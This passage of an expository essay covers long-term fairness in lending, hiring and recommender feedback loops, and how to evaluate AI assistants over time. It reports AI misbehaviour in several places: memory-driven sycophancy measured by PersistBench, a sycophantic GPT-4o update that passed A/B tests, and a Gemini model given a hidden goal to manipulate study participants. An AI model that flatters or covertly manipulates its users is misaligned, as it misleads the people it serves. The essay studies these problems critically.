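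Most of the other effects were measured by asking people about themselves. These include the political opinions on X, the lower satisfaction with friends after three weeks with an agreeable AI, and the attachment and interest in AI companions after four weeks with a warm one. Self-report is sometimes the only possible evidence, since nobody else can say how sad a person is. But people in a study of chatbots may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. In the DeepMind trial, people's self-reports also didn't reflect the extra personal facts found in their transcripts.

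The evidence for no effect is strongest for average mental health over a month, where Kirk's trial could have detected quite a small change. It is moderately strong for memory, which made little difference in two trials. For political polarization through recommended videos, the finding of no effect covers less than half an hour.

None of the chatbot trials discussed here lasted longer than four weeks or followed people for long afterwards, so it isn't known whether users' attachment fades or leads them to return to the chatbot. The chatbots influenced people, and some remembered them, but none was retrained on their reactions during the trial, so the trials tested only half of the feedback loop. Someone who has talked every day for two years to an assistant whose developer keeps adjusting it based on users' approval may have changed much more than these volunteers, or may have grown bored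 with it.

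## Can a system that treats groups fairly today make them less equal later?

A bank can quickly check whether its lending model treats two groups alike by running it on past applicants and comparing the results. Two static measures are common. A model satisfies demographic parity, or equal approval rates, if it approves the same share of applicants in each group. It satisfies equality of opportunity, or equal true positive rates, if it approves the same share of each group's applicants who would repay.

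A bank usually can't satisfy both measures when a larger share of one group would repay. In this invented example, 80 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay, compared with 50 of the 100 in group B.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers approved in A | Good borrowers approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
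| Equal true positive rates | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

The equal-approval rule gives loans to 15 more people in group B, but only seven of them would repay, and the other eight would end up with a default on their record. Neither measure reflects what happens to borrowers after the loan decision.

### A loan can leave the borrower worse off

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked how a round of lending would change a group's average credit score, which they took as a sign of how well the group was doing. In their simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, figures they chose rather than measured.

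If a borrower repays with probability p, her score changes on average by 75p − 150(1 − p), or 225p − 150, so it rises only if p is greater than two thirds. She gains 18.75 points on average if p is 0.75 but loses 15 if p is 0.6, even though she is still more likely to repay than default. The 15 extra borrowers in group B would together gain 525 points from their seven repayments and lose 1,200 from their eight defaults.

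In one version of the simulation, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits only from lending to people with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying. Without a fairness rule, it refuses everyone between 67 and 80 percent, though a loan would help them on average. A fairness rule can help by getting these people loans, but it does harm if it makes the bank lend to people who are much less likely to repay.

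A hypothetical group of 100 loan applicants shows both effects. Ten of them have a 90 percent chance of repaying, ten have a 75 percent chance, and the remaining 80 have a 60 percent chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 10% (the bank's own choice) | +5.3 |
| 20% | +7.1 |
| 50% | +2.6 |
| 80% | −1.9 |

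An equal-approval rule that raises the group's approval rate to 20 percent helps the group. At 50 percent, the group gains less than it would have without the rule, and at 80 percent its average score falls. The outcome depends largely on the other group, because the bank has to pick one rate for both. The most profitable common rate will be close to the most profitable rate for the larger group alone, so a small minority may get a rate that suits the larger group's finances rather than its own.

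Liu and her colleagues ran the calculation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with population shares of 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Requiring equal true positive rates did not, and neither did maximizing profit. When the researchers raised the loss to ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that no rule led it to make harmful loans. The researchers used real scores but modeled the changes in them, rather than observing what happened to those borrowers.

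Liu and colleagues proved that a bank required to equalize true positive rates can approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. They also found settings where this rule does harm and equal approval rates help, so banks should not always prefer it. They showed that fairness rules help in a wider range of cases when a bank underestimates how well a group repays. Such underestimates seem realistic, since a bank that has rarely lent to a group has little evidence about it.

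A lender that seeks only profit can also lower a group's average score. The profit-seeking bank in this model never does, but only because its loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repaid loan, is larger than the borrower's. A lender that lost as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan would break even on people with a 50 percent chance of repaying. It would profit from people with a 60 percent chance, while their scores fell on average. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) calls such people "extractive candidates".

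### Unequal standards that lead to equality

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, modelled hiring and came to almost the opposite conclusion about a very similar rule. In their model, two groups have the same spread of ability, but one has a worse reputation, meaning a smaller share of its members do well in skilled jobs. Training costs more for people in that group because they have less access to resources that make it easier.

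In a hypothetical example, two equally able students from different groups can each expect a course to add $5,000 to their pay. It costs the first student $4,000 and the second $7,000, so only the first takes it. An employer who hires whoever has taken the course, regardless of group, treats every applicant consistently but hires only the first student. The second student's group then has one fewer success, and training stays expensive for its next generation. Hu and Chen show that inequality can persist indefinitely in this way even if the employer isn't prejudiced.

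Their remedy requires employers to fill entry-level jobs from each group in proportion to its share of the population, so employers set a lower training requirement for the group with the worse reputation. If a shorter course costs the second student $4,500, she now takes it and gets an entry-level job. For later jobs, no group rule applies, and employers hire on individual records. As more members of her group do well, training gets cheaper for those who follow, and the two groups' reputations converge. Eventually employers would hire proportionally even without the rule.

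Hu and Chen also prove that, as long as employers want more skilled workers than they can find, the final state leaves the disadvantaged group better off than group-blind hiring would, and the other group no worse off. The proof compares only the end states, so applicants from the other group may still miss out on jobs in the years before the two groups' reputations meet.

Both models apply roughly the same rule, but their results differ mainly because of how they count people who are selected and then fail. In Liu's model, a failed borrower lowers the group's average. In Hu and Chen's, a group's reputation is the share of all its members who are doing well, so a worker who fails counts the same as one nobody hired. Hiring more of a group's members can therefore hardly hurt its reputation. Whether an equal-selection rule helps a real group depends partly on how much a failed attempt harms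 the person who makes it, since a bad loan can harm someone for years while a bad first job may do little damage.

### One decision or the long-run average

American civil rights law has long distinguished treating people alike from affecting them alike. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to systems that retrain on their users' responses. Equal treatment means that the system gives everyone the same information or offer in a single pass through the feedback loop, while equal impact concerns each person's average result over many passes.

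In their example, a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. This rule treats applicants equally, but $50,000 is more than four years' pay for someone who earns $12,000 a year. If one group has lower incomes, more of its members will default, and the lender will then refuse them. A limit of three times the applicant's salary treats people unequally, offering $36,000 to the person earning $12,000 and $180,000 to someone earning $60,000. But its impact may be more equal, because people who borrow what they can repay build up a credit history.

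Zhou and colleagues define equal impact using each person's average result over repeated rounds, such as the share of rounds in which she repays. As the number of rounds grows, this average must settle at a fixed value that is the same for everyone and does not depend on where anyone started. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Under the $50,000 rule, one early default shuts a person out for good, so her long-run average depends on her luck at the start.

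Even a simple formula can carry a starting disadvantage forward. The paper includes a scorecard that adds 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and subtracts 8.17 times the person's past default rate. Someone who earns more than $15,000 and has defaulted on half her loans scores about 1.7, while someone who earns less and has never defaulted scores 0. The formula is the same for everyone and doesn't use race, but income differs between racial groups.

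Equal impact has its own weakness, because a long-run average gives no weight to any limited period. Someone whom lenders refuse for 20 years and then approve forever has the same long-run average as someone they always approved. People live through only finitely many rounds, so equal impact can't replace a judgement of the whole trajectory. It works better as a warning sign that something in the loop needs explaining if the averages differ or depend on where people started.

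### A minority that gives up and leaves

People can often stop using a system that serves them badly, and then it no longer learns from them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, a group's users in the next round are the current users who stay, plus newcomers. The share who stay falls as the system's error rate for that group rises.

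Suppose 1,000 newcomers from each of two groups join every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals the system's error rate for that group. If the system gets 10 percent of requests wrong for the first group and 30 percent for the second, the first levels off at 10,000 users, when 1,000 leave and 1,000 join each round. The second levels off at about 3,300. It then makes up half of the newcomers but only a quarter of the users, so it supplies about a quarter of the training data.

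A model retrained to minimize average error will now fit the larger group more closely. If the error rates, which are invented here, move to 8 percent for the larger group and 40 percent for the smaller, the groups settle at 12,500 and 2,500 users, and the smaller one falls to a sixth of the total. The operator would see its total users rise from about 13,300 to 15,000 and its average error fall.

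Inequality can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups of equal size got almost equally accurate service at first. Chance differences left slightly fewer users in one group, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had nearly vanished from the data. Hashimoto and colleagues found that equal service is unstable in this way if improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for another and users are quick to leave.

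A voice assistant with a single speaking speed is one example. If half its users want slow speech and half want fast, a medium speed serves both groups equally badly. Once one group has a small majority, retraining shifts the speed towards that group's preference, and more people in the other group stop using the assistant. Letting each person set their own speed would remove the conflict, so personalisation can sometimes prevent this kind of unfairness.

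Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a different remedy for cases where the operator does not know who belongs to which group. Their method gives extra weight in training to the examples on which the model does worst, enough to protect any group above a chosen minimum size. They proved that this limits the error for every such group in each round. In a test with paid online workers using a text autocomplete tool, the method made minority users more satisfied than ordinary training did. It works best if error rates differ more between groups than within them. Otherwise, much of the extra weight may go to typing mistakes and odd requests that are not specific to any group.

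### Missing outcomes and the price of fairness

Work from 2025 and 2026 tests how far these early results hold when operators lack information or plan over many rounds. The most awkward finding concerns missing information. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to her. It turned down some of the good borrowers in the first table, so it would never know the totals of 80 and 50.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if a bank computes true positive rates only from its own borrowers, the gap between groups is always zero. Everyone in those records got a loan, so the approval rate among those who repaid is 100 percent in both groups. The bank could therefore report perfect equality of opportunity every year, regardless of whom it rejected.

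The obvious fix is to predict how the rejected applicants would have behaved, but errors in the prediction distort the measure. Under the equal-true-positive rule in the first table, the bank rejects 55 people in group B, of whom 15 would have repaid. If its model predicts that only four would have, the bank will report that it approved 35 of group B's 39 good borrowers, or 90 percent, when the true figure is 70 percent.

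Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo derive limits on the measured gap and the prediction error that together guarantee a small true gap. Their training method meets these limits partly by making the system more likely to approve some people whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. In partly simulated tests, the method did about as well as one that could see everyone's true outcome. But these approvals can harm the people who receive them. With Liu's figures, a loan made to learn about an applicant with a 50 percent chance of repaying would lower her credit score by 37.5 points on average.

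Fairness can also reduce the operator's profit. Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the share of the best possible profit that a bank gives up, in the worst case, to keep the groups' average scores close together. In a single round, the bank can lose nearly all of that profit, even if the two groups start out almost identical. They prove that the price can be low over many rounds, provided the bank invests in people who would benefit from a loan but are not yet profitable.

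A loan that looks like a loss in this year's accounts can lead to profit later if it makes the borrower more likely to repay future loans. Suppose an applicant has a 75 percent chance of repaying, and the bank earns 1 if a loan is repaid and loses 4 if she defaults. The bank loses 0.25 on average by lending to her. If two such loans raise her chance of repaying to 90 percent, each later loan earns 0.5 on average, so the bank breaks even after the third loan and profits from the fourth.

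*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), by the same three researchers as the work on missing outcomes, examines when a fairer rule benefits both sides. On past data, a bank choosing among the best available rules can be fairer only by accepting a loss. But once a rule is in use, it changes the applicants who come back, and the trade-off can disappear. If the rule never lowers any group's approval rate, the condition is that a loan to a disadvantaged applicant at the bank's break-even point leaves her less costly to the bank next time than a refusal would. With Liu's figures and a break-even point of 80 percent, such a loan raises her score by 30 points on average, so the condition is plausible. If the rule may also lower approvals for the better-off group, the bank's gain on one group must outweigh its loss on the other.

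The same work warns about scoring a model by its accuracy. If half of a group would have repaid their loans, a bank that rejects everyone in the group is wrong half the time. If bad loans have ruined the group's finances and only a tenth would now repay, the same policy is wrong only a tenth of the time. The error rate falls because the group is worse off, so anyone who tracked only that rate would mistake the change for progress.

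Simulations can follow such effects for longer. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lending market in which people's wealth changes with the loans they get, and groups that are repeatedly refused apply less often. A lender trained to equalize true positive rates reached its target early, then behaved like an ordinary profit-seeking lender because the target no longer constrained it. Between 15 and 26 percent of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to equalize the groups' wealth closed the gap between them, served nearly everyone, and earned two thirds of the maximum profit.

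This case for aiming at outcomes directly depends on an assumption about default. In this market, borrowers who fail to repay are no poorer than before, so a loan can only help them or leave them where they were, and lending to nearly everyone is bound to look good. With Liu's penalty of 150 points for default, lending that widely would hurt every borrower with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The simulation is better evidence for its other finding, that a lender can meet a target for its decisions while people's wealth stays unequal.

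While a system is in use, the gap between groups may also widen for other reasons, such as a factory closing in a town where one group mostly lives. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, divide the long-run gap into the direct effect of the decisions, their delayed effect through changes in people's circumstances, and a remainder due to the environment alone. They find that long-term fairness need not conflict with a short-term standard based on how equally people benefit from decisions. Requiring equal approval rates, however, can conflict with long-term fairness.

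### Do assistants serve some people worse?

The natural static measure of fairness for an assistant is the share of its answers that are correct and complete for each group, because an assistant doesn't approve or reject its users. Gaps in accuracy between groups aren't new. Hashimoto and colleagues cite 2016 work that found high error rates for minority accents in speech recognition, and other studies that found similar gaps in language identification and automatic video captions. Their model of departing users fits such services better than a bank, because people can stop using an assistant at any moment.

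A steady number of users is poor evidence that an AI assistant serves them all equally well. A bilingual user who gets stilted answers in Welsh can switch to English. The company keeps her as a customer and may count her as satisfied, but it loses the Welsh conversations it needed to improve the assistant's Welsh. Pupils whose school requires the assistant cannot stop using it, even if it serves them poorly.

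Differences in education could make groups less equal even if everyone keeps using the assistant. People who know a subject can spot a wrong answer and mark it down, while those who don't may give it a thumbs-up, as the traveller with the false booking did. If less educated users ask more questions whose answers they can't check, their ratings will reveal fewer of the assistant's mistakes. The company could then collect equal numbers of ratings from both groups and still improve its answers mainly for the group that was already better informed.

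An assistant can also vary its answers based on who it infers the user is. Training on ratings is enough to produce this, as happened when the simulated therapy chatbot singled out 2 percent of its users. Variation isn't unfair in itself. A nurse and a worried parent who ask about a dose of paracetamol may need different wording, but both need the daily limit. It makes more sense to judge equal treatment here by whether each of them can now give the medicine safely than by whether their replies are identical.

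Memory could widen or narrow such gaps. Suppose the tutoring assistant saves a note whenever a pupil has a bad week, which happens to 10 percent of pupils with a quiet place to study and 40 percent of those without. If a note leads to easier exercises that lower a pupil's year-end score by ten marks, the average gap between the groups grows by three marks. If it leads to extra help that raises the score by ten marks, the gap shrinks by three. The rule for saving notes is the same for every pupil in both cases, so someone who audited only that rule would find nothing wrong in either.

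There is some evidence that stored facts can make answers worse, since the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. But that result is an average across users, so it doesn't show whether one group is harmed more than another. The two large trials of memory, by Akbulut's and Kirk's teams, don't settle this either, because they mostly measured how people felt about the chatbot and what they told it. It is reasonable to suspect that memory widens differences in service between groups, and there is a clear mechanism by which it could, but these studies do not establish that it does.

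### Are these models too brittle to guide policy?

Specialists have called models of long-term fairness brittle, and the lending model shows why. With Liu's penalty of 150 points for a default, borrowers break even on average if their chance of repaying is two thirds. With a penalty of 75 points, the break-even chance would be one half, and with 300 points it would be four fifths. A person with a 60 percent chance of repaying would gain 15 points on average from a loan under the 75-point penalty but lose 75 under the 300-point one. A regulator who took an approval rate from the model would be relying on a guess about the size of the penalty.

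Other results depend just as much on their assumptions.

| Source | Result | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Chen | A temporary hiring rule leads to lasting equality | A lower entry standard leads people to train less and do worse at work |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Equal service becomes unequal | Badly served users stay and keep complaining |
| Jabbari and Wang | Fairness costs little in the long run | Borrowers take their improved scores to a rival bank |

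This is a good objection to using the models as forecasts. It is a much weaker defence of static measures, because anyone who relies on those also makes an assumption about the future. Inferring from equal approval rates that a group will be all right means assuming that loans never leave borrowers worse off, which few lenders or borrowers would believe.

Some conclusions from the models also don't depend on exact figures. A single plausible case in which fairness rules harm a disadvantaged group is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee the long-run protection many people expected, though it doesn't show how common such cases are. A borrower with an 85 percent chance of repaying gains on average from a loan whether a default lowers her score by 75, 150 or 300 points, so a bank that refuses her because of her group can't use uncertainty about the penalty as an excuse. Within that range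 of penalties, the size of the penalty determines whether a loan helps on average only for borrowers whose chance of repaying is between a half and four fifths.

Those people would do better to replace assumptions with measurements. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that takes a limit on long-term harm and keeps the probability of returning a model that exceeds it below a level the user chooses. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this type first learn from past data, then estimate the delayed effect of decisions from what later happened to people, and use that estimate to adjust the model.

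A bank could do the same by recording its borrowers' scores two years after each loan. It could then estimate how much a default lowers a borrower's score instead of assuming 150 points. The estimate would reflect only the borrowers it had accepted and the economy of those two years, so a recession could make it badly out of date. The bank could see that from the next year's scores, but not from equal approval rates.

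## What evaluation would show that a system works justly and does not merely work?

A school can test its pupils to find out whether its tutoring assistant raises marks. To judge whether the assistant treats them justly, the school also has to know how they would have done without it, what they can do on their own, and which of them were left worse off while the average rose. Developers' usual tests leave out most of this.

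A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Because the prompts are fixed, the user they represent cannot come to depend on the assistant, or stop asking her friends for advice, between one prompt and the next. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but one mention a week for ten weeks may point to a serious problem. A test that scores each conversation separately would find only one mention in each.

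A/B tests involve real people, but developers usually use them to measure clicks, ratings or return visits. These measures also go up if a system has made its users easier to please. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's A/B tests.

Averages can also conceal harm. Suppose an assistant imperceptibly improves the wellbeing of 98 percent of its users, by 0.02 standard deviations, and noticeably worsens that of the other 2 percent, by 0.5. The average change is 0.0196 − 0.01, or about +0.01, so the operator could truthfully report a small improvement.

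### A snapshot can point the wrong way

The timing of an evaluation matters as much as what it measures. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm users. In each run, they took a set share of their choices from a recommender's list of 20 items and made the rest on their own. Across runs, that share ranged from none to all. The recommender retrained every month for 24 months, and the researchers ran the simulation with eight kinds of recommender.

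The researchers measured how evenly each person's consumption was spread over the items that person had chosen. At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption. The difference was clear on Last.fm but slight on Amazon, where some recommenders reduced variety at moderate levels of reliance. Within each simulated population, however, individual variety fell steadily from month to month at every level of reliance. An evaluator who measured only at the end would miss this decline and might conclude that recommenders broaden people's tastes.

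Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in variety "illusory" and conclude that the feedback loop narrows what people consume. "Illusory" seems too strong, and the decline alone doesn't show that the loop narrows consumption. The decline also appeared at zero reliance, where nobody ever takes a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused it there. Habit is a likely cause, because the simulated people's own choices came largely from popular items and things they had chosen before. Reliance mainly changed how varied their consumption was at the start and had little effect on how that variety changed afterwards.

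Invented scores, with higher numbers for more variety, show how two sensible measurements can disagree.

| | Month 1 | Month 24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Recommendations only | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The recommender added ten points throughout and did not affect the decline. An evaluator can discover this only by following both groups over time. Someone who compares them only in month 24 will credit the recommender with ten points but miss the decline, and someone who follows only its users will blame it for their ten-point loss. An evaluation therefore needs both a no-system baseline and repeated measurement.

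The measure can also be misleading. On Last.fm, one recommender led people to spread their listening more evenly over the artists they already played, without leading them to new ones. A music service could report this as greater diversity, even though a listener hoping to discover new artists would have gained nothing.

### Choosing what to compare the system with

An evaluation of the tutoring assistant could begin with a lottery among the schools that want it. One group would go without the assistant for two years. Another would get a version that the company never retrains, and the rest would get the ordinary version, which the company keeps adjusting based on pupils' reactions.

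Comparing schools that have the fixed version with schools that have no assistant shows the effect of the original assistant. Comparing the fixed version with the retrained one shows what the feedback loop adds, which the chatbot trials so far have not measured. If pupils get the same marks with both versions but spend twice as long each evening using the retrained one, the retraining has probably made the assistant better at holding their attention.

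When people will not agree to go without a system, evaluators have to compare it with an earlier version. This can show whether an update made things better or worse, but not whether either version is good for people, because two equally flattering versions would produce no difference.

Many pupils in the comparison schools will use other chatbots at home, even without the school's assistant. The trial will therefore measure the difference between providing this assistant and leaving pupils to do what they otherwise would, which is probably what a school wants to know. Evaluators should still record outside use. In DeepMind's five-day trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues checked that their results held after accounting for participants' use of other AI systems.

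### What to measure, and how often

The evaluators would measure pupils' beliefs, wants, skills and relationships before pupils start using the assistant, every term while they use it, and some months after they stop. Beliefs might include how good a pupil thinks she is at algebra, which evaluators can compare with her work. Wants might include the subjects she hopes to take. For relationships, evaluators could record whom she asks for help when she is stuck.

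Pupils need to be tested without the assistant to measure their own skills. Suppose they average 66 with its help and 58 without it, while pupils in the comparison schools average 60. The assistant has raised marks by six points but left its users slightly less able to work alone. A school that tested pupils only with the assistant would miss the second effect.

Measuring people beforehand also makes the trial more precise, because evaluators can adjust for initial differences. If pupils' scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of pupils needed. Measurements during the trial show whether an effect grows, levels off or fades. These patterns call for different responses, even if they lead to the same final score.

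Evaluators should collect both people's accounts of themselves and records of what they do, since the two can disagree, as they did on personal disclosures in the DeepMind trial. Evaluators also need to read some of the conversations. In a two-day pilot for that trial with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main study.

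People drop out of long studies, and they may not do so at random. In the DeepMind trial, 108 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session did not complete all five. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers analysed only those who finished, which is reasonable for a five-day study. Over two years, however, the pupils whom an assistant serves worst may be the first to stop using it or to change schools. Evaluators should try to test everyone whom the lottery assigned to the assistant, including those who stopped using it after a week.

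### Finding a harm that affects two people in 100

Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group, enough to give them at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations after correcting for testing several outcomes at once. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

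Suppose the tutoring assistant lowers the wellbeing of 2 percent of pupils by 0.5 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, which is a thirtieth of the 0.30 that a trial with 380 people in each group could detect. Detecting it would take 30², or 900, times as many people, which is 342,000 in each group. If a trial with 380 in each group found no difference, that would provide almost no evidence about whether such a harm exists, though in a country with a million pupils it would affect 20,000 of them.

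Evaluators would need far fewer participants if they could recruit the people likely to be affected. If they could identify the susceptible 2 percent perfectly, the effect among participants would be 0.5, and about 137 people in each group would be enough (380 × (0.30/0.5)²). They would have to screen about 13,700 people to find the 274 needed for two groups.

No real questionnaire is perfect. Suppose one flags 80 percent of susceptible pupils and 10 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 pupils, it flags 160 of the 200 who are susceptible and 980 of the 9,800 who are not. Only 14 percent of the flagged pupils are susceptible, so the average effect among them is about 0.07.

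| Who takes part | Average effect | People in each group | People screened for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.01 | 342,000 | none |
| Pupils flagged by the questionnaire | 0.07 | about 6,900 | about 122,000 |
| Susceptible pupils only | 0.50 | about 137 | about 13,700 |

Screening with even a mediocre questionnaire reduces the trial to about a fiftieth of its size. But the questionnaire has to identify the susceptible pupils, and nobody yet knows reliably who is susceptible to what. Evaluators could start with pupils who are lonely, recently bereaved or far behind in class. They should name these groups before the trial starts, because searching 40 groups afterwards at the usual 5 percent significance threshold would be expected to turn up about two apparent effects by chance.

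Counting serious cases is another way to find a concentrated harm. Suppose 1 percent of pupils would have a severe crisis in any two-year period, and the assistant raises this to 2 percent. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial measuring this one outcome would need about 3,100 pupils in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. This method works only for harms severe enough to be counted as cases, so it would miss a group of pupils who had all become somewhat less happy.

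The most susceptible pupils are not always the worst-off, so the evaluation should report results for both. A pupil with no quiet place to study may be unmoved by flattery, while a lonely pupil with excellent marks may be very open to it. Rawls's difference principle is about the worst-off pupils, and a concern with manipulation is more about the susceptible ones. The trial also needs enough pupils of each kind to give a separate result. To detect an effect of 0.30 in each of four kinds of pupil, it needs about 380 of each kind in every arm, or 1,520 pupils per arm.

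### Asking people whom the system has not changed

Because an assistant can influence how people judge it, the evaluators should ask pupils and parents beforehand which changes they would welcome and which they would object to. They should ask again at the end, after explaining how the assistant chose its answers and what it seems to have changed. As in Alice's case, an objection then would count for more than approval.

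A lottery decided which schools got the assistant, so pupils in the comparison group are much like its users would have been without its influence. Evaluators could show both groups the same description of the results, for example that pupils with the assistant chose physics more often and asked classmates for help less often.

If 80 percent of users and 75 percent of non-users approve, the approval doesn't seem to depend much on the assistant's influence. If the figures are 80 and 30 percent, it probably does. The assistant may have made its users less critical, or they may have learned from experience that they didn't miss their classmates' help. Letting some non-users try the assistant for a month, then asking any who changed their minds why, could help separate these explanations. Neither group is automatically the right judge, but a large gap between them is a reason not to rely on the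 users' approval.

### Testing conduct apart from effects

An evaluation has to examine a system's conduct separately from its effects on people. An assistant that lies to a pupil has behaved badly even if she doesn't believe the lie, and an assistant whose every reply looks fine may still leave her less willing to work alone.

A team that overlaps with the one behind the five-day trial has tested both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of swaying them. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics on some participants. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that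 favoured one side.

To measure conduct, the researchers had another model search the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. To measure effects, they recorded how people's views moved on a 100-point scale and whether people then acted on them, for instance by giving up part of their bonus to a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.)

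On public policy, the chatbot was more effective than the cards on most measures, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. On investments, that instruction made the chatbot better at strengthening views people already held, though not at reversing them or at getting people to invest their own bonus. On supplements, the chatbot without the instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The researchers conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict how much it sways people. A developer therefore can't measure harm by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts.

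Results from one country may not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference.

These studies are limited as evidence about an assistant in daily use. Each person had one conversation, and the stakes were low because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm. The measured effects include honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The comparison group read one-sided cards, so the results measure what the chatbot added to one-sided reading, which may be less than its whole effect. The studies are good evidence that a model with a hidden goal can change what people think and do in a single sitting, but they don't show whether an assistant that nobody instructed to persuade would sway its users over a year.

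### What a failure rate of 98 percent means

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests only conduct, specifically whether an assistant's memory of a user makes it sycophantic. Each of the 200 sycophancy test cases combines invented facts about a user with a neutral question. A case might include a note that the user considers himself a gifted investor, followed by a question about how to divide some savings. The median failure rate across 18 models, most of them released in 2025, was nearly 98 percent.

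The researchers created the cases with a search program that kept and refined those most likely to make models fail. They then tried the most effective cases on further models and had people check that each was realistic. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the 98 percent figure cannot show how often assistants with memory flatter their users in ordinary use.

The scoring also raises the figure, because a model failed a case if any one of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 59 percent of cases under this rule but 36 percent when it gave only one reply. The median across the 18 models with one reply was about 87 percent. Another AI model did the scoring, and in a check on 50 replies it agreed with people 78 percent of the time about whether a reply had failed.

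A comparison without memory is more informative than the headline result. When the researchers removed the stored facts, five models still failed about 30 percent of cases on average. Some of those failures may be judging errors, because the judge could still see the facts and might have mistaken a coincidence for flattery. Even so, the large drop is good evidence that stored beliefs made these models more sycophantic in these cases. *PersistBench* also seems reliable for ranking models, since people who compared replies from eight models ranked them in much the same order.

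The benchmark doesn't measure any effect on a person. The large trials of memory found little effect on how people felt about a chatbot, which is compatible with the benchmark's results. The trials covered everyday conversations over a few days or weeks, while the benchmark covers difficult questions about what users believe and how they see themselves. A model might handle everyday conversations well but these questions badly.

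Conduct tests can also cover fair procedure. Evaluators could put 100 known errors into test accounts, such as classifying a pupil as weak at algebra because she had flu. They could then complain about each error through the ordinary channels and count how many the school and the company correct within a week, which gives a result that can be interpreted without a psychological scale.

### Effects on people who never used the system

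A trial that gives the assistant to only some pupils in a school can mismeasure its effect, because the other pupils may be affected too. A teacher may give less time to those without the assistant, or pupils who have it may pass on its explanations. To measure such effects, evaluators could give the assistant to nobody in some schools and to a random half of the pupils in others.

| Pupils | Average mark |
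|---|---|
| Schools with no assistant | 60 |
| Mixed schools, pupils with the assistant | 66 |
| Mixed schools, pupils without it | 57 |

Compared with pupils in schools without the assistant, its users gained six marks and the other pupils in the mixed schools lost three. Someone who looked only at the mixed schools would credit the assistant with the whole nine-mark gap. If the other pupils had instead risen to 63 because their friends shared explanations, the gap would be only three marks, and the same person would underestimate the benefit.

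A trial that assigns whole schools rather than individual pupils needs many more pupils, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in marks lies between schools, and 100 pupils take part at each, the required number of pupils rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. A trial that needed 380 pupils in each group would need about 4,140 in each group, from 42 schools.

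Some effects appear only across a whole market or society. In the Amazon simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, full reliance on one recommender concentrated purchases on the most popular items. The Gini coefficient for sales across items, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Customers' own purchases stayed almost as varied, so a survey of customers might have shown no problem. The losses would fall on sellers of less popular goods, who might never have used the recommender.

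### When the model changes halfway through

Cursor retrains its coding model about every five hours, so a two-year trial at that rate would cover roughly 3,500 versions. Before the trial starts, evaluators need to set a rule for which changes matter and what to do about them.

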